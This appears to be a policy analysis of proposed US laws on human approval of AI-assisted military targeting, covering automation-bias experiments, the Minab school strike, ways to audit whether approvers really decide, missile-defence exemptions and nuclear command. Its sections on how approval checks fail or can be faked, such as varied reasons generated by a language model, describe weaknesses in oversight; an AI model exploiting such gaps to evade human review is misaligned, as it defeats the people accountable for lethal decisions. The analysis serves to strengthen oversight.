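Section 4 of Gillibrand's bill requires the Secretary of Defense to identify an "accountable human decision-maker or accountable chain of decision-makers" for a high-consequence AI application, with authority that matches the risk. Allowing a chain makes it easy for people to blame one another, so the bill would be better if it required the Secretary to name one person in the chain who makes the final decision.

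The approving official must have the commander's intent and the limits of the mission in writing, so that they can notice when a recommended target is lawful but unrelated to the purpose of the operation. They must also have enough training on what the application can do, where its limits are and how it fails. General training in AI would not be enough. An officer who approves targets should know, for instance, if the image-recognition model performs badly in snow.

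The approver must be able to see the basis for significant outputs, but only "to the extent technically feasible". For a language model, this exception could remove most of the duty, since nobody can fully trace how the model reached its answer. The Department can nearly always supply other information, such as the sources the system used, how old they are and the system's error rate in tests. The bill should require this information, along with a warning when the system's reasoning cannot be explained. Contractors own much of the information, so Deeks advises Australia to include access to training data and known limitations in their contracts.

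The power to pause or override the system matters most once it is running. An Under Secretary who approved a tool in March must be able to withdraw it in June without waiting for a new review.

The last requirement is a procedure for sending doubts, strange outputs and serious incidents to other people for review. An analyst who thinks a building on the list has become a clinic needs someone to report that to. But section 4 does not require an attack to wait for the answer, so the missile could land before anyone reviews the concern. For targets that are not urgent, a doubt raised through this procedure should stop the attack until a named officer resolves it in writing.

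The bill's "as appropriate" loophole also applies to all five items, and section 4 does not mention time. Even an approver with excellent training and information cannot use them in ten seconds. Experiments are needed to find out whether officials who have everything on this list catch errors.

### Absence, succession and lost communications

An approval rule has to work when the named official is asleep, ill or out of contact. Travel is rarely a problem, because a President can approve a decision by secure telephone and have someone else record it. The covert action law is a good model for urgent cases. If there is no time for a written finding, someone must record the President's decision as it is made, and a written finding must follow within 48 hours. The President may not approve an operation that has already taken place.

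The Twenty-fifth Amendment covers presidential incapacity. A President can transfer power to the Vice President in writing, as Biden did for 85 minutes in November 2021 while under anaesthetic, or the Vice President and a majority of the cabinet can declare the President unable to serve. But if a healthy President is unreachable for twenty minutes because communications have failed, no one automatically gains the power to decide.

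Cabinet departments have deputies, but the handover can go wrong. In January 2024, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin was in the hospital for three days before the White House found out. Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks had taken over some of his duties without knowing why. An approval law should list two or three successors by office, all confirmed by the Senate, and require the department to tell the White House and every affected command whenever authority changes hands. It should also return authority to the original official as soon as they are available.

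Lost communications are the hardest case. They create the strongest argument for predelegation, but if a system gained permission to attack whenever its link failed, an adversary could trigger an attack by jamming the link, and a software fault could also trigger one. By default, losing contact should therefore give the system no new authority to use force. Any exception should be a written, time-limited order for a purpose such as "local defense", as Gillibrand's bill calls it, meaning the protection of a defined area or valuable asset for an approved period. Authority to strike the attacker's territory should stay with a person, and the system alone should not determine whether communications have failed.

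## Checking that the approver really decides

An official can have all the training, papers and authority that Gillibrand's bill lists and still approve whatever the system recommends. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to control AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Whether they are right depends on how often people catch a machine's mistakes. Researchers have run few experiments on this with military tasks, and even fewer with soldiers.

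### Experiments on following a machine's advice

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, seven or ten seconds to decide whether each pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, participants then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either thoroughly tested or still in testing, and randomized whether the advice was right.

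People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated probability of a change was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with some, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do. If so, a one-day course meant to make approving officials more careful could make them more trusting of AI instead.

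It often made sense for participants to take the advice and change their answers. Some of the advice was right, and the participants had got only about 53 per cent of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing.

The survey dates from 2022 and is outdated as evidence about AI systems. No AI took part in it, and probably few of the participants had much experience with language models.

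The best recent evidence comes from *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), which repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The paper compares their results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look at the picture gave the right answer, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the comparison group.

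Those figures understate the problem, because the advice was right in many of the trials. When the researchers looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and practice scores, they estimated that cadets followed it about 8 per cent of the time and the public about 18 per cent.

Both groups made the opposite mistake much more often, rejecting correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. Kahn and colleagues caution that some of these people may have been confident in their own answer. But they also point out that wrongly overruling a machine can kill people, as when the American warship shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988. The ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and the crew rejected that result.

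The cadets changed their answer in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the researchers described the adviser as well tested, and in 4.6 per cent when they described the adviser as still in testing. Whether the adviser was a person or a machine made little difference. Relying on the label is sensible if it is true, but it means that an Under Secretary who certifies a system carelessly could mislead hundreds of officers who never met the people who ran the tests.

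Kahn and colleagues describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. The results are encouraging, but the participants were cadets, who are still students, and nobody's life depended on their answers. The experiment also required everyone to choose an answer before seeing the advice, whereas an officer working down a list of recommended targets sees the recommendation first and has no earlier answer to compare it with. The cadets could check the advice by looking at the aircraft's wings and tail, but an officer who sees a roof in a satellite image may have no way to tell what is under it.

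For these reasons, officers in a real campaign probably follow wrong advice more often than the cadets did. The advice in the experiment was also only a label, "friendly" or "hostile". A current language model can support a wrong recommendation with a page of fluent argument, and neither experiment tested how people respond to that.

Better systems may make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An officer who has seen 300 good recommendations in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be bad.

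### Rules on human oversight in civilian government

Civilian agencies have required human oversight of algorithms for longer than armed forces have. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Some restricted decisions made solely by machines, and others stressed that officials could depart from the algorithm's advice. Seven required "meaningful" human input, but none of the seven defined it precisely.

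Green concluded that people mostly cannot do what these policies require of them. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, which led to more people in jail. The usual remedies did not work well either. In some experiments, explaining an algorithm's output made people trust it more even when it was wrong, and automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify.

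One exception was Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. The evidence on judges is also debatable, because a judge who detains someone against the algorithm's advice may be putting more weight on public safety, and researchers can't score that choice as right or wrong the way they can score the identification of an aircraft. All of this research predates current AI, and most of it concerns risk scores and image matching.

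Green also warns that oversight rules can give false comfort and shift blame onto junior officials, a risk that does not depend on the technology. Green proposes that agencies show *before* they adopt an algorithm that people can oversee it effectively, and publish that evidence for review and approval.

The Pentagon could check that approvers really decide by having the officers who will use a targeting system review files with known errors, and counting how many errors they find. The Coons-Reed bill comes close, since it requires a demonstration with the actual controls and training. But that demonstration would show only that the system can allow human judgment, without measuring how often its operators catch mistakes.

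### The Patriot shootdowns and the Lavender reports

The two Patriot accidents of 2003 killed three airmen, two British and one American. Horowitz and Kahn describe a cascade of human and machine failures. The automated tracking failed, as did the equipment meant to distinguish friendly aircraft from enemy ones, and established practice was to rely on the automated settings. An investigator who studied only the operator's last ten seconds would have missed that practice. The Patriot is also an old case, with software far simpler than today's AI, but an armed force can still set a default that leaves its operators little to decide.

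The reports about Gaza are harder to assess because the claim about 20-second Lavender reviews came from unnamed intelligence officers, and the Israeli military disputed their account of how it used the system. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were "likely incorrect", but they say so only in a footnote, which does not settle the matter. They cite a 2024 Washington Post investigation and attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept.

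If the standard for approving a strike is loose, longer reviews will not protect many people. An officer who spends an hour confirming that a man meets that standard will still approve the strike. An audit of approvals therefore has to examine the standard as well as the time spent on each review.

### What is known about the Minab school

The most important recent case is the strike on a school in Minab on 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war. Two cruise missiles hit the building. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reported that a United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, and attributed the strike to the United States. Iranian state media gave a higher toll. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* (2026) reported that a preliminary American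 inquiry had also found the United States responsible.

As of 26 November, O'Connor noted, the Pentagon had still not released its findings, so most of what the public knows about the cause comes from unnamed people who spoke to journalists. They broadly agree that the intelligence was out of date. Bloomberg's sources, as summarised by EconoTimes, said military records still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. According to a Los Angeles Times report cited by the technology website The Decoder, an analyst had noticed changes at the site years before, but investigators found that the analyst's note had been missed and that some military systems did not communicate with one another.

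Accounts of AI's role are less complete. According to Bloomberg's sources, Maven included the school among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day, and some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. In March, by contrast, Albergotti's (2026) sources for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* cites New York Times reporting that the attack on the school did not necessarily involve the version of Maven that used Claude.

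These accounts are compatible, because Maven could have passed on an old record that people then failed to question. Out-of-date records have also caused similar disasters without AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade partly because military databases had the wrong location for it. Nobody has publicly shown that Claude selected the school, or that officers would have rejected the target if Maven had not recommended it.

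The most damaging allegation is that senior commanders who approved the strikes bypassed warnings that intelligence on possible targets was severely out of date. Cohen reported this for CNN in July in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The warnings appeared in the Pentagon's own software for developing targets, according to The New Arab's summary of CNN's reporting, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

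Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said that "a human made that final call, not Claude", according to Amnesty International USA. Retired general David Petraeus also believes a person decided. If they are right, the strike had the human approval that many proposed laws would require, and more than 150 people died anyway. A law that required only a signature would not have prevented this, but one that barred approval until someone had resolved the warning might have saved the school.

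The military has since changed its procedures. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), which also draws on Bloomberg, describes dozens of changes to Maven. The system can now reassess the underlying intelligence, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use. Central Command has also added more open-source material and stricter reviews of planned targets. But Maven cannot correct the military's authoritative databases, so an error that an analyst notices could reappear in a later target list unless somebody fixes the original record.

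### How errors get past two checks

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the second check. The numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real system.

Suppose a system makes 600 recommendations a day and 5 per cent of them, or 30, are wrong. The approving officers catch 40 per cent of these errors, or 12, and approve the other 18. A second team then checks the approved targets against different sources and catches 70 per cent of the remaining errors, so about five get through.

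Suppose the second team uses the same database as the first, errors included. It may still notice a typing mistake or a wrong coordinate, but it could easily catch only 5 per cent of the errors the first team missed. In that case, 17 of the 18 errors go undetected, and the commander believes that two teams have checked every target.

The volume of work also affects how many errors get through. Ten officers who each spend ten hours a day on reviews have ten minutes for each of 600 recommendations. If the system starts to produce 1,200 a day and nobody hires more officers, they have five minutes for each. If both teams kept their old catch rates, the errors that got through would double to about 11 a day. But officers with half the time probably catch fewer errors. If both catch rates fell by half, about 31 errors would get through each day, nearly six times as many as before.

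| Illustrative case | Wrong recommendations | Pass the approving officers | Pass the second check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 a day, second check uses independent data | 30 | 18 | 5 |
| 600 a day, second check uses the same data | 30 | 18 | 17 |
| 1,200 a day, catch rates unchanged | 60 | 36 | 11 |
| 1,200 a day, both catch rates halved | 60 | 48 | 31 |

The calculation may be too optimistic, because the errors that the first team misses are likely to be the harder ones. A second team that catches 70 per cent of errors in a test may therefore catch fewer in practice. Errors can also come in clusters. Steven Feldstein, the former State Department official, told O'Connor that because AI does so much of the work of combining intelligence, a design flaw can easily lead to "outsized problems". For example, one bad update could mislabel forty clinics overnight, and an average error rate would not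 reveal that risk.

In the Iran war, the number of targets rose while the military cut staff who might have provided an independent check. Congress had created a Pentagon office to prevent accidental attacks on civilians, but Defense Secretary Hegseth sharply scaled it back, according to Michigan Public (2026). Bloomberg's sources said civilian-harm specialists did not assess the Minab site before the strike, and linked this partly to staff cuts.

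An approval law could deal with volume by limiting how many targets one officer may approve in a shift. A commander who wanted more targets approved would then have to add reviewers. The limit should vary with the kind of target, because an officer can review an isolated radar station faster than an apartment building.

### Signs of an empty approval

An auditor can't see whether an officer thought about a decision, but the software can record much of what the officer did. All the available measures are useful, but any of them can mislead.

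The time between opening a file and approving it is the easiest measure to collect. If an officer approves 60 complicated targets at 15 seconds each, the officer can't have read the files. But a short time can be legitimate, since a commander who studied an airfield for two weeks before the war needs only a moment to confirm that nothing has changed. A long time doesn't prove much either, since the officer may have left the file open during lunch. A minimum-time rule makes the measure less informative, because everyone will wait for the required number of seconds. Auditors should compare the time with the length of the file and check which documents the officer opened.

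The share of recommendations that officers reject seems a more direct measure, but it is hard to interpret. Officers may reject few recommendations because the system is good, or many because they are bad at judging it. Some regulators have relied on this measure anyway. Green cites European and British guidance under which a decision may count as solely automated if the human reviewer agrees with the algorithm too often. An auditor should still look into an officer who has approved 5,000 targets in a row.

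In the example of 600 recommendations, officers who reject only the 12 errors they find have a rejection rate of 2 per cent. If they also reject 57 of the 570 good recommendations, the rate rises to 11.5 per cent and they look much more independent, although they have caught no more errors. A quota for rejections would be worse still, because officers could meet it by rejecting a few unimportant targets each day. The auditor therefore has to find out how many of the rejections were right.

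Planted errors come closest to measuring whether the approver really decides. An auditor inserts files with known mistakes into the queue and counts how many the officers find. Airport security software similarly adds fake images of weapons to X-ray scans and records whether the screener notices them. The results are reliable only with enough test files. If officers catch 40 per cent of 100 planted errors, their true detection rate is probably within about ten percentage points of that. With 20 planted errors, the margin is more than twenty points.

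A planted target must never reach a weapon, so the software has to block it automatically after the officer's decision. Officers may also learn to recognize the fakes, or dismiss a suspicious real target as another test. The planted errors have to resemble real ones. To test whether anyone could catch the mistake at Minab, the auditor would have to plant an old but official-looking record and leave the contrary evidence in a different database, not just misspell a place name.

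Written reasons are another kind of evidence. If approvals routinely lack a reason, or 200 of them contain the same sentence, the officers may not be considering each case. But lawyers often prefer standard wording, and two similar targets may deserve the same explanation. Variety is also easy to fake, since a language model can write 600 different reasons in a few minutes. It would be better to require officers to state particular facts, such as the date of the most recent image and the source of the claim that the building is military. The auditor can then compare these with the file.

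The reporting on Minab suggests also measuring how often officers approve a target while a warning about it remains open. This could have exposed the alleged problem on the first day of the war. But the measure can mislead if the software attaches a warning to nearly everything, because officers will learn to ignore warnings and an auditor won't be able to tell serious cases from routine ones. The software should therefore reserve its strongest warnings for problems that would normally stop an attack, and a commander who bypasses one should have to explain why.

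None of these measures can replace a full second review of some decisions. A separate team could take 30 of the day's approved targets at random and investigate each with its own sources. If those sources were good enough to expose every mistake, the team would find about one a day at the illustrative error rate, or nearly 30 in a month. A month's results would be enough to show whether the approvals were getting much better or worse. Ideally the team would finish before the attack, but a review completed afterward would still help with later targets.

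Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", rather than whether a human or a machine decides. The check has to address the right question. Cohen reports that the military completed the first two stages of its damage assessment within a week of the Minab strike. Those stages cover basic matters such as whether the missiles hit and damaged the intended target, so a strike that destroys a school can pass them if the school was on the target list. By early July, the military had not ordered the third stage, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence to work out what happened.

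### Secrecy and the "double black box"

Deeks uses the phrase "double black box" to explain why outsiders find it so hard to check any of this. The inner box is the AI system, whose reasoning even its developers can't fully explain. The outer box is the secrecy of the agencies that use it. A journalist or a court can investigate a civilian algorithm that wrongly denies people welfare payments, because the people affected know the result and can complain. In a war, the file on a target is classified, and the target doesn't see it.

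Since the Minab strike, secrecy has hindered even people inside the government. Cohen's sources said that Central Command had "locked down" information from interviews with the service members involved, so only a handful of officers could see it. Other commanders still attacking Iran might have used it to avoid the same mistake. The sources also said that the Pentagon and Central Command had restricted access to basic planning details the services used to share.

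An American official gave CNN a different explanation. The official said that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage of the damage assessment, and that the delay after investigators submitted their findings in April occurred because the failures went back years and needed further study. That is plausible for a complicated case, but EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that senior officials planned to delay publication until after the 3 November midterm elections. The findings were still secret three weeks after the vote. The Senate Armed Services Committee has tried to force their release by limiting Hegseth's travel funds.

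Internal auditors also need protection. In 2025, a Defense Intelligence Agency assessment contradicted Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities. The assessment angered the White House and Hegseth, and the agency's director later lost his job. Cohen's sources said that senior leaders did not want a repeat after Minab. People who measure whether approvals work should therefore not report to the commander who gives them.

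Some secrecy is reasonable. If the Pentagon published which kinds of camouflage its reviewers fail to notice, an enemy would use them. The government could give the full logs to inspectors with security clearances and release only totals to the public, after a delay. Those totals could include the number of approvals, the share given despite an unresolved warning and the percentage of planted errors that officers caught. Publishing them would show the public a good deal about whether officers really decide, while revealing little to an enemy about any particular target.

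An inspector given access to the secret system still couldn't see how the model reached its recommendation, but could run the same model again with one record corrected and see whether the recommendation changes. At Minab, this could show how much the old entry in the database mattered. This test works only if the Department has kept the original data, the instructions and the exact version of the model. A contractor that updates its software every few weeks may not keep old versions unless the law or its contract requires it.

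## Decisions that must be made in minutes: missile defence and nuclear weapons

A second review of a target takes at least several minutes. The crew of a ship under missile attack may have less than one minute, and a President who receives warning of a nuclear attack may have about ten. The main bills exempt much of missile defence from their rules on human control, but nearly all the Senate bills specifically ban machine decisions about nuclear weapons.

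### Intercepting an incoming attack

A missile that flies just above the sea stays below the horizon until it is perhaps 25 kilometres from its target ship. At twice the speed of sound, about 680 metres a second, it covers that distance in 37 seconds. In that time the crew has to detect it, make sure it is not a friendly aircraft and fire early enough to hit it. If ten such missiles arrived together, an officer who had to approve each shot would have less than four seconds for each.

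Navies therefore let some weapons fire without a person approving each shot. Once a crew has switched the American Phalanx gun to automatic, it can find, track and shoot at an incoming missile. Aegis, on larger warships, and Patriot, on land, also have automatic modes. People still decide when to switch these modes on and what the system should treat as a threat. A mistake usually does little harm when the target really is a missile, because nobody is inside it. The danger is that the system mistakes an aircraft for a missile, as Patriot did in 2003.

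The Coons-Reed bill in the U.S. Senate exempts autonomous weapons that attack "materiel targets" (equipment, not people) "to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". A saturation attack sends more missiles or drones than the defenders can handle one at a time. An operator must supervise these weapons. Beyer's bill in the U.S. House of Representatives exempts any American missile defence system. It also exempts other systems "designed to intercept, deflect, or engage missiles, munitions, or other weapons" when an enemy uses those weapons against the United States or its forces. Beyer's exemption does not require supervision, although the Pentagon's directive would still apply.

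Both bills exempt some weapons from duties that would not slow down an interception. Coons-Reed's testing rules apply only to systems under its general policy, which does not cover the exempt weapons. The weapons that people control least during an attack would therefore not need realistic testing. Only the bill's separate ban on lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment" would still apply to them. Beyer's bill would not require the Secretary to identify the commander responsible for an exempt system, though the Secretary could do so weeks before an attack. A better exemption would remove only the requirement to approve each shot.

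### How a defensive exemption can spread

Suppose the crew can also see the truck that launched the missile. "Intercept" normally means stopping a weapon on its way, but Coons-Reed refers to *attempted* attacks, and a launcher is a materiel target. A government lawyer could argue that destroying a truck as it prepares to fire intercepts an attempted attack. The soldiers operating the truck would die, even though the stated target was equipment.

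The second exemption in Coons-Reed is wider because it does not mention interception. It covers supervised autonomous weapons that attack materiel targets to defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels already on operations. Under this exemption, a weapon protecting a patrol drone could destroy a coastal radar and kill its crew. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 has the same exemption for uncrewed craft, but its 2023 text limits the interception exemption to the local defence of crewed platforms and of installations with people in them, a limit that Coons-Reed omits.

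Beyer's wording has a different weakness, since it depends mostly on what a system is and what it was designed to do. The Navy's SM-6 missile can intercept other missiles and attack ships, so an officer who used it against a ship could claim that the exemption for missile defence systems still applied. A launcher that has just fired is arguably one of the "other weapons" in use against American forces, so a system designed to attack launchers might qualify too.

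Striking a launcher is a different kind of decision from shooting down its missile. The launcher is usually on the enemy's territory, and the system may have identified the wrong vehicle. The launcher may also carry nuclear weapons. China's DF-26 missile, for example, can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. Guerra (2024), in *Modernizing Arms Control*, warns that an opponent could misread a conventional strike as the start of an attack on its nuclear forces. An exemption written for a ship's gun could lead to an automated attack that a nuclear-armed state sees as an attempt to disarm it.

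The Coons-Reed exemption for non-lethal cyber tools does not require supervision. The need for speed is a good reason to let software block malicious traffic on the military's own network, but a weaker reason to let it strike back. Investigators may need days or weeks to identify an attacker, who may have worked through computers in a third country. A counterattack could damage those computers and leave the attacker untouched. If it disabled a rival's air defences, the rival might reasonably expect a bombing raid to follow.

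A drafter can prevent this expansion by exempting a particular use of a system instead of the whole system. The exemption could cover attacks on a weapon already moving towards the protected ship or base, within a stated distance and under an operator's supervision. For cyber defence, it could cover action on the defender's own networks. Attacks on launchers and foreign computers would still need the usual approval. A mobile launcher might drive away or fire again while an officer decides, but the officer has minutes to do so, and a commander can approve attacks in advance on particular launchers that have already opened fire.

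### From missile warning to presidential order

Nobody is proposing to exempt nuclear weapons in this way, but the President would also have very little time to choose a response. Trevithick (2025), in *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal*, puts it at tens of minutes at best, and possibly much less.

The exact procedures are secret, so the timeline below is approximate and draws mainly on public estimates by Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who studied nuclear command for decades. It assumes that Russia has fired land-based missiles, which take about 30 minutes to reach the United States. The last column lists what AI could do, not necessarily what it does now.

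| Minutes after launch | What happens | Where AI could enter |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Infrared satellites detect heat from the rocket engines | **Inform:** distinguish a launch from a fire or reflected sunlight |
| 1–4 | Warning crews judge whether the attack is real | **Inform:** combine sensor data and estimate the chance of an attack |
| 4–8 | Officers reach the President and describe the options | **Inform or recommend:** predict where the missiles will land, draft and rank responses |
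| 8–18 | The President decides, while ground radars may confirm or contradict the satellites | **Recommend:** answer questions and propose a response |
| 18–20 | The President proves their identity with a code, and a command centre sends the order | **Carry out:** prepare the order and choose how to send it |
| 20–25 | Launch crews check the order and fire the land-based missiles | **Carry out:** fire without a crew |
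| About 30 | The first Russian warheads arrive | |

These times are generous, because warheads from a submarine near the American coast might arrive in 12 minutes, and the same steps would then leave the President almost no time to decide. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs of having six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar screen.

American officers have described several of these uses as goals. Major General Ty Neuman, then responsible for plans at the Air Force's nuclear command, told a conference in 2025 that AI should find the fastest and most secure path for a launch order. Another officer on the panel wanted AI to predict equipment failures and spot cyber threats. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, which is in charge of American nuclear forces, wanted to give the President options within a couple of minutes instead of a couple of hours. They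 all rejected letting a machine decide on nuclear use. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) reports that by March 2026 Cotton's successor was describing AI as "now integral" to the command's mission of analysing large streams of data.

Neuman expects signals to travel in so many directions that a human operator could not tell which paths an enemy had compromised, and therefore thinks AI must choose the path. But Neuman also wants a human in the loop to make sure the transmitted data is right, because an AI system is only as good as its data. An operator who can't judge the paths can't really check the system's choice. The operator could still compare the order that arrived with the order the President gave, and a rule should require that check.

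A President with ten minutes to decide must now choose mainly from plans that officers and lawyers prepared long before the crisis. Under Cotton's faster planning, software might produce a new plan in two minutes. This would give the President more flexibility, but almost nobody would have reviewed the plan. Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, similarly warns that speed may weaken human oversight of the plans as well as of the final decision.

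### What Petrov's doubt contributed

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty in the warning centre near Moscow, told superiors that it was a false alarm. He expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles, and he did not fully trust the satellite system, which was new. Ground radar had not confirmed the launches either. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had apparently triggered the alarm.

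Petrov's doubt kept a false report from going up the chain of command as a confirmed attack. He intervened at the second step of the timeline, before any leader had to make a decision. A law that required only a human decision to launch would not have required a human in Petrov's role.

A simple calculation shows why this kind of doubt is useful. Suppose a warning system checks for an attack every minute, never misses one, and gives a false alarm once in a million checks. It will produce about one false alarm every two years. If the chance of a real attack is one in 1,000 each year, there will be more than 500 false alarms for every real one. But in a week so tense that the chance of an attack is one in 100, an alarm is about as likely to be real as false. The numbers are invented, but they show that an officer can't judge an alarm by the sensor's accuracy alone and must also consider the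 political situation. In September 1983 that situation was very bad. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier. Petrov later put the odds that the alarm that night was real at about even.

It is uncertain whether Petrov prevented a nuclear war, as people often say he did. He had no authority to launch missiles, and if he had reported an attack, his superiors might have waited for the radars, which would have shown nothing. The case also can't show that people are generally good at telling false alarms from real attacks. An officer with the same doubts could dismiss a real attack, and another officer might have trusted the computer that night.

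Petrov's case also does not rule out that software could have done as well. Programmers could write rules that lower the system's confidence when it detects only five missiles or when radar finds none. It would be harder to program Petrov's suspicion that the whole satellite system was unreliable, because a system that is wrong about its data may also be wrong about its own accuracy. Guerra describes how a modern model could fail in this way, by classifying radar reflections from disturbed air as missiles or by treating a routine exercise as preparation for war because it resembles a pattern in its training data. Developers have almost no data from real nuclear attacks, so they have to train and test such models largely on simulations.

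Petrov's superiors later reprimanded him for failing to keep the log properly during the alarm. A law that depends on operators to raise doubts should protect them from punishment when they do.

### What the commitments cover

Some of the many promises governments have made about human control of nuclear weapons cover only the launch. *Informing* a decision includes giving the warning and advice that come before it, and *executing* it means carrying out the order.

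Section 1638 of the US defence act for fiscal 2025 is the only American text here that Congress has enacted. It sets a US policy that AI "should not compromise" nuclear safeguards, including the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". A crew turning its launch keys would be such an action. The provision mentions the execution of a decision but not the warning or advice behind it. It also protects "the validation of communications from command authorities", so it covers AI that checks whether a launch order is genuine. The section also expresses Congress's view that AI could strengthen early-warning networks and make planning more efficient, according to AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*.

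The policy statement has legal status, and CustomsMobile's copy of the US Code prints it in the notes to a section on nuclear strategy. But "should not" is weak wording, and the provision sets no penalty, bans no spending and makes no official responsible. Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu, who according to Lieu's office wrote the provision, cited it in September 2026 when they asked Trump to seek a similar promise from China's leader, Xi Jinping. According to IANS's *Urge China to keep humans over AI in nukes* (2026), their letter described the section as something the United States "already requires", which overstates its force.

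Markey and Lieu had proposed a stricter law in 2023. AIP's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* describes the bill's purpose as barring federal funds for launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous weapon system that lacks "meaningful human control". The bill had 20 Democratic and five Republican co-sponsors, but Congress did not pass it. A spending ban is stronger than a policy statement because officials who violate the ban can face penalties.

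Executive Gov (2023) reported that this bill would write the Pentagon's 2022 nuclear policy into law. That policy promised a human in the loop for every action "critical to informing and executing" the President's decisions on nuclear use. The bill's ban was narrower because it covered only autonomous weapon systems, not programs that warn of an attack or compare possible responses. The Senate committee's draft defence bill for fiscal 2027 has a similar gap. It bars AI from the decision to launch but, as Liang notes, omits Gillibrand's ban on AI in nuclear targeting.

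The White House used the broader wording in its 2024 framework for AI in national security, which prohibited agencies from using AI to remove a human from the loop in actions critical to informing and executing the President's nuclear decisions. The framework is a presidential instruction to agencies, so a later President can withdraw it without Congress's approval.

In May 2026 the Trump administration made a similar promise in its report to a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* quotes the report as promising a human in the loop "in all cases" for "informing and executing the President's decisions". The 2022 text required a person for "all actions critical to" informing the President, a phrase the 2026 text omits. One analyst who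 forwards an AI-written warning might therefore satisfy the new wording, though the drafters may only have wanted a shorter sentence.

Both versions also use the phrase "in the loop", which the Pentagon defined in 2012 for weapons. The definition doesn't specify what a person must do with a missile warning. They could examine the raw satellite data or just read the label "attack".

In 2022, Britain, France and the United States jointly promised human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. Britain had already promised that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times". The word "political" is useful because it excludes a system in which the only humans involved are military officers. France repeated the joint promise in 2026.

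China and Russia are vaguer. A Chinese policy paper of November 2025 calls for humans to take "the ultimate responsibility" and for "all relevant weapons systems" to be under human control. Responsibility alone would not ensure control, because a government could hold generals responsible for systems they barely controlled. Russia's 2026 report says, in an unofficial machine translation, that people's involvement and judgment have a "decisive role" in nuclear matters. Russia does not specify whether that includes the warning stage. It has also opposed using "meaningful human control" in international agreements, because international law does not clearly define the term.

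| Commitment | Key words | Does it bind? | Are warning and advice covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1638 | "positive human actions in execution" | Enacted, but only as a statement of policy | No |
| Markey-Lieu bill | "meaningful human control" | No, Congress did not pass it | No, unless the system is a weapon |
| US-British-French paper, 2022 | "informing and executing" | Politically only | Yes, for "critical" actions |
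| White House framework, 2024 | "informing and executing" | Agencies, while a President keeps it | Yes, for "critical" actions |
| Biden-Xi statement, 2024 | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Politically only | No |
| US treaty report, 2026 | "informing and executing" | Politically only | Yes, but one person may be enough |
| British strategy, 2022 | "human political control" | As national policy | Unclear |
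| Chinese policy paper, 2025 | "ultimate responsibility" | As national policy | Unclear |
| Russian treaty report, 2026 | "decisive role" | As national policy | Unclear |

Biden and Xi's statement covers only the decision itself, but it was significant as a joint commitment by two rivals. After Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Unlike the earlier statement, Bessent's summary of the later understanding does not mention nuclear weapons. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

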